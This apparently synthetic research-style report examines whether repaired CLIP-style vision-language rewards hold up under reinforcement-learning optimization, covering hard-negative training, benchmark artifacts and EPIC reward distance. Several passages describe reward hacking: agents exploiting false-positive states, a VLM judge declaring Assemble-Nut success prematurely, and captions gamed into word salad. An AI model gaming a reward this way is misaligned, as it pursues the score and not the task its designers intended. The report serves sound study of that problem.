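# Testing repaired vision-language rewards under reinforcement learning optimization pressure

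## How an image-text model becomes a reward, and how a policy tests it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs can score how well an image matches a sentence, and researchers use that score as a reward to train robots and software agents. They describe the finished task in a sentence, and the agent gets a higher reward the better the scene matches it, so they don't have to program a separate reward for every task. However, CLIP, a model often used for this, tends to give nearly the same score to a correct scene and an incorrect one made of the same objects and colours. Several repairs usually improve results on fixed sets of test images and captions, but it is much less clear whether they still work once an agent trains on the score.

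### From a sentence to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state (such as the positions of two cubes and a robot arm), the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. A reward function gives a number at each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A policy can meet this goal even if the reward function doesn't express what the designer wanted. So it helps to distinguish the true reward, which the designer has in mind, from the proxy reward, which the policy trains on.

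CLIP can supply the proxy. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector of the same length. A training batch of N matching pairs has N² possible image-text pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the N real pairs and lowers it for the others.

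Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{g(l) \cdot f(\psi(s))}{\|g(l)\| \, \|f(\psi(s))\|}$$

Here $l$ is the task description, $\psi(s)$ is a picture of state $s$, $g$ is the text encoder and $f$ is the image encoder. One description was "a humanoid robot kneeling". The text vector has to be computed only once. The simulator then renders a picture of each new state, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector.

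In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) vary this method by comparing how well the image matches the goal description and other descriptions. They then give a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a threshold. Other researchers don't use cosine similarity and instead prompt a text-generating VLM to classify the outcome as success or failure.

### The red cube and the blue cube

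The descriptions "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words, and the scenes they describe contain the same objects in the same colours. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words cannot tell the descriptions apart. Scoring a scene by the words it matches, while ignoring their order, relations or attributes, is a compositional error.

CLIP makes this error often. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, paired images with two captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP picked the right caption 56% of the time on simple rendered shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of rendered animals, where chance is 50%. Yet on the rendered shapes, linear classifiers identified which colour belonged to which object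 with 96% accuracy from the image vector alone and 100% from the text vector alone. Both vectors contain the information, but the cosine between them mostly fails to reflect it.

CLIP may represent relations such as "on" and "beneath" even less well. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, edited one concept in a caption and measured how far CLIP's text vector moved. The old and new vectors had an average cosine of 0.943 after a change of colour and 0.992 after a change of spatial relation, so the relation edits hardly moved the vector. That gap alone is weak evidence, since a colour edit could alter several sentences of a caption and a relation edit altered only one. Their other test is closer to the two cubes. They swapped subject and object ("cat on mat" became "mat on cat") and trained a classifier to tell original from swapped captions by the text vector. Its accuracy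 was 57.4%, against 50% for guessing, and part of that margin may arise because cats on mats are more plausible than mats on cats.

A repair that only adjusts the vectors takes little compute, and it might be enough to bring the colours into the score if both vectors contain them. It can recover little about which object is on top if the text encoder has already lost most of that information. The two cubes don't fit neatly into either case, because the reversed sentence swaps the colours as well as the subject and object.

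*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) hypothesizes that CLIP turned out this way because its training does little to make it learn word order or composition. CLIP is trained to match captions with images, and a model can do that well on existing datasets without using either.

Now give "a red cube on a blue cube" to a robot arm as its reward. The cubes start side by side, and that scene scores $b$. The right stack scores $c$, and the wrong stack scores $c'$, slightly less. Suppose the wrong stack takes $k$ fewer steps to build, perhaps because the blue cube is nearer the gripper. In a long episode where the arm builds one stack and then leaves it alone, the wrong stack brings the higher return whenever

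$$c' - b > \gamma^k (c - b)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 10$, the factor $\gamma^k$ is about 0.90. A wrong stack that gives 95% of the right stack's gain therefore yields more discounted reward, even though the model ranks the two scenes correctly. Exploration makes this worse, because once the arm has learned to build the wrong stack, it has to take the cubes apart and pass through lower-scoring states to reach the right one. With CLIP, $c'$ may not even be below $c$.

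In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on VLM rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agents tended to take the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in some direction, and neglected harder ones that required good timing.

### Three repairs

Rocamonde and colleagues introduced baseline projection, which pairs the task description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", with a neutral one, such as "a humanoid robot". Before scoring, it moves the image vector towards the line through the two text vectors to remove image content unrelated to the difference between the descriptions.

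A hard negative is a wrong caption, image or instruction that differs only slightly from the right one, such as a caption with the colours swapped. Training on hard negatives penalizes the model when it scores the wrong version as high as the right one.

Task fine-tuning trains the model further on data from the game or robot task the agent will face. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used trajectories from expert agents and labelled them with internal information from the game engine.

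### What a policy does to an imperfect score

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, $\hat{R}(s) = R(s) + e(s)$. A static test evaluates the proxy on fixed data that no policy has chosen, so it averages the error over the states in that data. Training a policy pushes the agent towards states where $R + e$ is high, which can happen because $e$ is large and positive.

A reward model can be accurate on a static test but not on the states a trained policy visits. Suppose one image in a thousand is a false positive, meaning a failed state with a high proxy reward, and the model judges all the others correctly, so it scores 99.9% on that test. If the agent can produce that kind of image at will, and more easily than it can do the task, a well-trained policy may end up in such a state in every episode.

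The opposite mistake is a false negative, where a state that should receive a reward doesn't get one. Huang and colleagues argue that false negatives do less harm than false positives. A missing reward leaves the agent with less guidance, whereas a false one leads it in the wrong direction, and it may later have to redo the work.

Optimization pressure is how hard and how long a policy searches for high proxy reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quantified it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, they gave policies a bonus for acting randomly, with weight α, and defined the pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$, so pressure rises as the bonus shrinks. They tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return at full pressure was below a peak it had reached at lower pressure. So an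 imperfect proxy often does no damage of this kind. The percentage does not carry over to CLIP, because these proxies were mixtures of randomly drawn reward functions, while CLIP's errors follow a pattern.

The usual explanation for such a drop is a shift in the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

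When the proxy reward rises while the true return stalls or falls, the policy is reward hacking. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give a clear example, with a text-generating VLM as the judge of a simulated robot task called Assemble-Nut. The model often reported success too early, for example while the arm was still picking the nut up. Over training the predicted reward climbed, and the agent never once completed the task. (Their remedy, another kind of repair, is to rewrite the instruction given to the VLM with the help of a few demonstrations.)

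Baumli and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. They did not observe this with their CLIP rewards within their training budget, but a longer or harder search would apply more pressure. The Assemble-Nut agent would not obviously fit their definition, since it had no true success to lose. Leaving it out would be odd, so this report also counts cases where true success stalls.

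### Changing the picture or changing the words

In control tasks, the description stays fixed and the policy changes the picture by moving a robot or playing a game. In image captioning, the picture stays fixed and the policy writes the text. A robot can only produce scenes that physics allows, but a captioning policy can produce any string of words, so it can directly exploit a weakness in how the reward judges grammar or word order. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) reports an example. The reward was CLIP's cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by 2.5, and one caption of parked planes ended in "motion position area motionn".

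The difference also affects what a repair has to achieve. Here are invented scores for the two cubes:

| Picture | Score for "a red cube on a blue cube" | Score for "a blue cube on a red cube" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red on blue | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Blue on red | 0.31 | 0.32 |

A benchmark that shows one picture and offers two captions compares scores within a row, and this model picks the right caption in both rows. A robot given the instruction "a red cube on a blue cube" is rewarded using the scores in the first column, where the wrong stack scores higher (0.31 against 0.30). Training on wrong captions targets the comparisons within rows, and it may or may not fix those within columns.

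### Three ways to judge the reward

Researchers can compute the correlation between the VLM reward and the true reward over a chosen set of states, or a reward distance such as EPIC, which ignores certain differences between rewards that don't change the best policy. They can also train a policy on the VLM reward and measure the policy's true return, or have human raters judge the policy if nobody has written down the true reward.

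Correlation and distance take little compute to measure, but someone has to choose the states beforehand and may miss the ones a policy would find. Training a policy takes far more compute, and the result holds only for that learning algorithm and amount of training. Rocamonde and colleagues trained policies but left robustness to optimization pressure for future work. Even the static gains need careful interpretation, because *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) concludes that existing benchmarks significantly overstated the improvements from hard negatives. It is still an open question whether a repair that raises static scores also raises the true return of a policy trained on the repaired reward.

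## Hard-negative training and what retrieval benchmarks show

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* proposes adding hard negatives to CLIP's training batches to make the model sensitive to word order. The resulting model, NegCLIP, became the standard example of hard-negative training, and many later repairs change either the wrong captions used to train it or its loss.

### Adding wrong captions to the batch

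Each batch starts with N images and their captions. For each caption, a program makes a wrong version by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". For each image, the program also draws one of its three nearest neighbours by CLIP similarity and adds it to the batch, along with that neighbour's right and wrong captions.

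The model now scores every image against 2N captions instead of N. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and real caption $k$, and $s^-_{ik}$ the similarity between image $i$ and wrong caption $k$. Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024), in *TripletCLIP*, write the image-to-text loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s^-_{ik}/\tau}}$$

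The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to small differences. The second sum in the denominator is the only change from CLIP. The text-to-image loss still matches each real caption to its image in the batch. It leaves out the wrong captions because no image matches them.

Suppose the picture of a red cube on a blue cube scores 0.30 with the right caption and 0.29 with the wrong one, and τ is 0.01. If these were the only two captions, the loss would be about 0.31. Widening the gap to 0.05 lowers the loss to about 0.007, whether the right score rises to 0.34, the wrong one falls to 0.25, or both fall and end up 0.05 apart. Adding a constant to every score in the batch changes neither the image-to-text nor the text-to-image loss, so the training does not determine the overall level of the scores.

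The first results looked very good. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases, each with one image, its correct caption and one or more altered captions. After fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos, CLIP's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes, where chance is 50%. In two other tests, the model chooses between the correct caption and four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%. Accuracy on these tests rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%.

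### Wrong captions that sound wrong

You can tell without seeing the photo that "The grass is eating the horse" is a wrong caption for almost any image. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well models could score on existing benchmarks using only the text. They gave the captions, without the images, to a model that rates how plausible a statement is and to a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 pretrained CLIP models tested.

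They then built a benchmark, SugarCrepe, without these giveaways. ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions, and people removed any that still fitted the image. The researchers then balanced the set so that the wrong caption was more plausible or grammatical than the right one as often as the reverse. On SugarCrepe, both text-only models score about 50%, which is chance.

Here are some of their results, in percent. The "older tests" are versions of ARO and another benchmark, CREPE, that they rebuilt from COCO captions.

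| CLIP model | Replaced words, older tests | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, older tests | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 75.7 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuned on replaced words | 94.5 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 74.9 |
| Fine-tuned on swapped words | 82.9 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| Humans | 95.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

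Training on replaced words brought CLIP to nearly human accuracy on the matching older test, but on SugarCrepe it added only 3.5 points beyond ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. No fine-tuned variant gained more than 10 points over that control in any SugarCrepe category, and the best one was still 23 points behind humans on swaps. The best model beats pretrained CLIP by 12.9 points on swaps, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 7.6 of those.

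An even clearer case is a variant they trained on captions with "no" or "not" added. It scored 99.5% on the older negation test, slightly above humans, but stayed within 0.6 points of the control in every SugarCrepe category. The model could pass the older test by treating those two words as a sign of a wrong caption. Similarly, *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that CoN-CLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on negated captions, scored 99.7% on held-out data from its own training set but 25.7% on a test from another source. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models collapse when fine-tuned on synthetic negation data and match queries to unrelated images.

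Some algebra shows what such gains are worth to a robot. Take two scenes, each with its own correct caption. Any four scores can be written like this:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene 1 | $m + a + b + d$ | $m + a - b - d$ |
| Scene 2 | $m - a + b - d$ | $m - a - b + d$ |

Here $m$ is the average score, $a$ is a preference for scene 1 regardless of the caption, and $b$ is a preference for caption 1 regardless of the scene. Only $d$ measures whether the right pairings outscore the wrong ones. A benchmark that shows scene 1 with both captions counts the model as correct whenever $b + d > 0$. If caption 2 sounds odd, training can make $b$ large, and the model then passes even when $d = 0$.

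A robot whose instruction is caption 1 needs scene 1 to outscore scene 2, which requires $a + d > 0$. This condition doesn't include the preference for natural-sounding captions, so any benchmark gain that came from that preference doesn't help the robot tell the scenes apart. In the invented cube scores from the previous section, $a = -0.01$, $b = 0$ and $d = 0.005$, so $b + d$ is positive but $a + d$ is negative.

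Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-CLIP* that a model can satisfy the usual training objective with a caption preference that persists even when the image is replaced. They therefore compare the gap between two captions' scores on the right image with the gap on an unrelated image. Any preference that depends only on the text cancels out, so the model has to use the image to lower this part of the loss.

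### Correct captions that score too low

A hard positive is a caption that differs slightly from the original but is still correct. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* gives the example of a photo of brown grass. CLIP scored "brown grass" at 0.236, "blue grass" at 0.240 and "chestnut grass" at 0.249. A model fine-tuned on hard negatives scored them at 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. The fine-tuned model correctly ranked "brown grass" above "blue grass", but it gave its lowest score to "chestnut grass", which is a correct paraphrase.

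The paper's test set adds a hard positive to each of about 56,000 existing cases. Roughly half replace a word or phrase with one of similar meaning, and the rest change the order of two phrases without changing which adjective goes with which noun. The stricter test requires both correct captions to outscore the wrong one. These are the percentages for replaced words:

| CLIP model | Original caption beats wrong one | Both correct captions beat wrong one |
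| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Humans | 97 | 97 |

DAC-LLM is a CLIP model fine-tuned on hard negatives and on detailed captions from a language model. Its lead over pretrained CLIP shrinks from 26 points to 2. NegCLIP starts with a smaller lead but keeps most of it, so the loss varies a lot between methods.

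During hard-negative training, every slightly altered caption is wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss by detecting signs of alteration and scoring those captions low, without learning which alterations change the meaning. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this explanation. They were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for wrong ones and 0.131 for correct paraphrases, compared with 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229 for pretrained CLIP.

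Retrieval depends only on the order of the candidates, so a model can lower all its scores without affecting the results if the order stays the same. A reward uses the score itself. If a system counts the task as done when the score passes 0.20, a correct caption with an average score would pass with CLIP and fail with DAC-LLM. A new threshold would easily fix this. If the score fell by the same amount in every state, the best policy would stay the same in episodes of fixed length.

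Uneven changes are harder to deal with. Asking for "a chestnut horse" instead of "a brown horse" may noticeably change the agent's reward for the same task. Designers also often subtract a penalty for energy or time from the reward, so whether the task is worth doing depends on the size of the reward gap between a right and a wrong scene. The averages above compare captions for fixed images, so they don't show how unevenly the scores change from one scene to another.

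Training on both kinds of altered caption helps, but only for the kinds it includes. A model trained with only reordered hard positives scored 51.6% on the stricter replaced-word test, while the model trained with both kinds scored 58.0%.

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) applied the same idea to SugarCrepe by adding a second correct caption in different words. In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) compared earlier repairs on both benchmarks. On swapped words, DAC-LLM scored 74.6% on SugarCrepe, above pretrained CLIP's 62.7%, but 32.2% on SugarCrepe++, below CLIP's 45.7%. NegCLIP scored 56.4% on the same SugarCrepe++ test, so its gain on swaps was not just a reaction to altered wording.

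Their own method, CLIC, joins two unrelated photos into one image. It trains on four correct captions for the joined image and one wrong caption, which a program makes by swapping a word between the two descriptions. One of the correct captions reverses the order of the two descriptions, so the model learns that some changes don't alter the meaning. The best version scored 61.5% on the same SugarCrepe++ swaps.

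### Choosing the scene instead of the caption

ARO, SugarCrepe and the image-text part of SugarCrepe++ all fix the image and vary the caption, whereas a robot's reward does the reverse. Winoground, an older benchmark of 400 cases, tests both directions. Each case has two images and two captions that use the same words. One of the benchmark's scores counts the cases where the model picks the right image for both captions, which requires $d > |a|$. In the comparison by Peleg and colleagues, CLIP and NegCLIP both got 11.0%, while random scores would get 25%. Hard-negative training apparently made no difference to choosing images, although Winoground is small and models can fail on it for other reasons, such as tiny or out-of-focus objects.

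*BiVLC* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark that tests both choosing a caption for an image and choosing an image for a caption, and found that models trained specifically to choose captions did poorly on it. This is unsurprising given the NegCLIP loss, which contrasts real captions with similar photos, but hardly ever with photos of the same scene with two colours exchanged.

An obvious remedy is to generate images of the wrong captions, as Patel and colleagues did with a text-to-image model to train TripletCLIP. It beat NegCLIP by more than 6 points on SugarCrepe when both were trained from scratch. However, its loss is the sum of two NegCLIP losses, one for the real images and one for the generated images. The loss compares the two captions for each image, but never compares a real image with its generated counterpart for the same caption. This favours a $d$ larger than $|b|$, so a text-only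 preference is no longer enough, but it does not directly constrain $a$.

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, April 2026) tested several of these repairs more strictly. Its benchmark, BISCOR-CTRL, uses images of simple rendered 3D objects. Each case has two images and two captions, and the images differ only in one exchanged property (colour, size, material or quantity). A model gets credit only if it picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions, which in the notation above means that $d$ must exceed both $|a|$ and $|b|$. The paper also used this group score for BiVLC.

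| Model | SugarCrepe accuracy (%) | BiVLC group score (%) | BISCOR-CTRL group score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 73.0 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| NegCLIP | 83.6 | 44.9 | 1.8 |
| TripletCLIP | 82.6 | 35.2 | 1.2 |
| Random scores | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Random scores would succeed one time in six, because the two right pairings have to get the two highest of four scores. CLIP and NegCLIP do far worse than that on BISCOR-CTRL because, in nearly every case, they give one picture or one caption higher scores overall, and this outweighs the small difference that the right pairing makes.

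NegCLIP's 10.6-point gain on SugarCrepe and its 0.4-point gain on BISCOR-CTRL are on different scales, so they shouldn't be compared directly. But NegCLIP gained 8.1 points on BiVLC under the same strict scoring as BISCOR-CTRL, so the scoring alone can't explain the 0.4-point gain. A more likely reason is that SugarCrepe, BiVLC and NegCLIP's training data all use COCO photos, while BISCOR-CTRL uses rendered shapes. Those shapes look more like the scenes in a robot simulator than COCO photos do.

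A group score of 1.8% doesn't mean that a reward based on NegCLIP would be wrong 98% of the time, because a robot with one instruction needs only one of the four comparisons to be correct. When a preference for one picture outweighs everything else, the reward orders the two scenes correctly for one instruction and incorrectly for the other.

### Finer alignment, and training without hard negatives

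Miranda and colleagues attribute much of CLIP's poor performance to its comparing one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole caption. To test this, they left CLIP's encoders unchanged, cut the image into crops and split the caption into phrases such as "black cat". They matched each phrase, and the full caption, with its best crop and averaged the similarities. The score on BISCOR-CTRL rose from 1.4% to 24.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from colour (76.5%) and material (15.7%), and quantity didn't improve.

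They then trained a small network to match images and captions using CLIP's vectors for individual image patches and words. After training on COCO, it scored 15.1% on BISCOR-CTRL. The same network scored 1.2% when given only CLIP's overall image and text vectors, and fine-tuning all of CLIP on the same data gave 1.4%. This is good evidence that CLIP's encoders contain usable information that the ordinary score doesn't capture. Adding hard negatives to the small network's training data raised its SugarCrepe accuracy from 80.9% to 86.3% but lowered its BISCOR-CTRL score to 13.2%. Even 15.1% is slightly below chance, though the same method reached 30.0% with a newer model, Perception Encoder.

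It's also unclear how much this would help with the two cubes. "A red cube on a blue cube" and its reverse both contain the phrases "red cube" and "blue cube", and both stacks contain both cubes, so matching phrases to crops can tell the stacks apart only through the full caption, which CLIP already handles badly. BISCOR-CTRL has no category for spatial relations. Wei and colleagues also refine the match between words and image patches over frozen encoders. They found that their method corrected errors about which attribute belongs to which object but introduced new spatial errors.

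In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) train without wrong captions. They fine-tune SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, to match each image with short phrases from its caption, such as "a red couch". Many photos contain a couch and something red, so matching individual words works less well for a short phrase than for a long caption. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, their method raised accuracy on SugarCrepe++ from 73.5% to 79.7% for replaced words and from 49.8% to 55.2% for swaps. On SugarCrepe, the gain was 4.6 points for swapped attributes but only 2.0 for swapped objects, and the cube captions involve both. These tests again vary the caption and not the scene.

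Hard negatives can also train text-generating VLMs, which some researchers use to judge whether an agent has succeeded. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned three such models on multiple-choice questions, each with two slightly wrong answers. The models' accuracy on spatial questions from an independent benchmark rose by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. For the model that gained most, about two-thirds of the gain appeared even on relation words that had been only wrong answers in training, so it had learned more than which answers to favour.

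The study also found familiar problems. On 500 questions about parts and wholes, six models answered 66% to 95% correctly when a plain grey image replaced the photo, although chance was 33%. One of the fine-tuned models, LLaVA-1.5, became more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether an object was in the picture. If the same bias carried over to questions about whether an agent had finished its task, it would produce more false positives.

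These failures all occurred without a policy optimizing against the model. The models learned regularities in the incorrect captions during ordinary training, and benchmarks with the same regularities made this look like better understanding. So a repaired model may be no better than CLIP at comparing a robot's scenes even before policy training begins. If a policy trained on its reward then fails, the policy may have found rare states that fool the model, or the repair may never have worked on ordinary scenes of that task. Checking the reward on ordinary scenes before training the policy helps distinguish these two causes.

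## What correlation and reward-distance scores measure

Computing correlations and reward distances is much faster than training a policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) computed a rough version of their distance for five rewards on a simple movement task in 17 seconds, and estimated that training policies on those rewards would take about four hours.

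### Three correlations

The Pearson correlation ρ measures how close pairs of numbers come to lying on a rising straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on one, 0 if there is no linear trend and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change it.

One option is to correlate the two rewards step by step within a trajectory. Here are invented rewards for two attempts at a task, of which only attempt A succeeds:

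| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt A, true reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attempt A, proxy reward | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Attempt B, true reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Attempt B, proxy reward | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The correlation is 1 within each attempt, yet the proxy's total is higher for the failed attempt. A correlation within one trajectory doesn't capture differences in level between trajectories, which could come from something as trivial as the lighting. Pooling all six steps gives a correlation of exactly 0, so the same data can have a step-level correlation of 1 or 0 depending on how the researchers grouped the steps.

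Correlating the total returns of different trajectories would expose the problem in the table. However, totals don't show which steps earned the reward, so they can't show whether the proxy would guide an agent that is still learning. Totals can also depend on length. If the proxy gives about 0.25 to every picture, longer trajectories have higher totals, and the correlation will look good whenever the successful trajectories are the long ones.

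When starting positions vary, two rewards can also have poorly correlated returns even though the same policy is best under both. For example, a bonus that depends only on where the agent starts changes the returns but can't affect which policy is best. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that always have the same best policy. The return distance between the rewards was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37.

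The third correlation is between the order of the frames in a video and the progress the model predicts for each frame. It is popular for robot videos because it needs no true reward, only the assumption that a successful demonstration makes steady progress. But a model that counted frames would score 1. A model that ignored colour would also score 1 on a video of an arm building the wrong stack of cubes, since reaching, grasping and lifting look much the same for both stacks. The score can also be too low for a correct reward that stays at 0 until the task is done, because most frames get the same value.

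(Some researchers also correlate results across reward models, for instance each model's offline accuracy with the success of the policies trained on it, but that evaluates the offline test itself.)

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Two rewards that always lead to the same best policy can still look different when they are correlated directly. The usual reason is potential shaping, which assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a trajectory, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's number and a discounted term for the end remain. In a long enough trajectory the end term vanishes, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

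EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward with a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. Suppose shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by 5. The first term and the average reward for leaving $s$ both fall by 5, and the formula subtracts the second from the first, so the changes cancel. The term with $R(s',A,S')$ cancels the effect of shaping at the state the agent reaches, and the last term removes a constant.

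The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical forms. Researchers compute it over a coverage distribution, a set of transitions with a weight for each. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

CLIP scores a picture of a single state, so its reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. If the true reward also depends only on that state, every average in the canonical form is a multiple of the mean reward $\bar R$. The terms $\gamma\bar R$ and $-\gamma\bar R$ cancel, and Rocamonde and colleagues prove that only this is left:

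$$C(R)(s') = R(s') - \bar R$$

Here, converting a reward to canonical form only subtracts its average, and Pearson correlation ignores constants. EPIC is therefore plain correlation on another scale, so Rocamonde and colleagues could compute it for their humanoid from human labels of single images. It also shares any weakness of plain correlation. The canonical form would matter for a reward given for each improvement in the score, since much of such a reward can be shaping.

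For a true reward of 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the correlation has another simple form:

$$\rho = \frac{(m_1 - m_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the proxy's average scores for goal states and other states, $p$ is the share of goal states, and σ is the standard deviation of all the proxy scores. So the correlation depends both on how well the proxy separates the two groups on average and on the share of goal states the researchers include. Suppose the averages differ by twice the standard deviation within each group. The correlation is then 0.71 if half the states are goals, 0.51 if a tenth are, and 0.20 if a hundredth are, even though the reward model is the same.

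### One failure state among 1,000

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally weighted states, 100 are goals with a true reward of 1, and the other 900 have a true reward of 0. The proxy gives 0.9 to every goal, 0.1 to 899 of the other states, and 1.0 to one failure state.

The proxy's average is 0.1809 and its standard deviation is 0.2414. For the true reward they are 0.1 and 0.3. The average product of the two rewards is 0.09, so

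$$\rho = \frac{0.09 - 0.1809 \times 0.1}{0.2414 \times 0.3} \approx 0.993, \qquad D_{\text{EPIC}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-0.993}{2}} \approx 0.06$$

Both numbers look excellent, but if an agent can go to any state and stay there, the best policy for the proxy is to stay in the failure state, where the agent collects 1.0 per step from the proxy and nothing from the true reward. The policy's regret, the true return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward, is then as large as it can be.

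Suppose the agent can't reach the failure state, perhaps because the arm is too short. The highest proxy reward it can get is then 0.9, which only goals give, so the policy that maximizes the proxy also earns the full true reward. The correlation and the EPIC distance over the same 1,000 states don't change. If the researchers knew the state was unreachable, they could drop it, and the correlation would become exactly 1 and the distance exactly 0, because the remaining proxy scores equal 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true reward.

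A proxy can also have a poor correlation and a perfect best policy. Let a second proxy give 0.6 to goals, 0.5 to half of the other states and 0 to the rest:

| Proxy | Correlation | EPIC distance | True reward per step under the proxy's best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, failure state reachable | 0.993 | 0.06 | 0 |
| First, failure state unreachable | 0.993 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1 |

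The second proxy's low correlation isn't meaningless, because in practice an agent might get stuck in one of that proxy's 0.5 states. Still, a repair that turned the second proxy into the first would improve both static scores a lot while ruining the best policy.

A stricter cut-off for the distance doesn't solve this. If there are a million states, a tenth of them goals, and still only one such failure state, the EPIC distance falls to about 0.002 but the regret is still total. The distance falls because the failure state is rarer in the data, but this doesn't reduce the regret if a policy can still reach that state.

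### Coverage and the EPIC regret bound

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with the same flaw, called Mirage, to make their method fail. The agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They compared Mirage with four learned rewards and trained policies on all of them. "Random coverage" below comes from a policy that takes random actions, and "mixed coverage" from one that switches between random and expert actions. Returns closer to zero are better.

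| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
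| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

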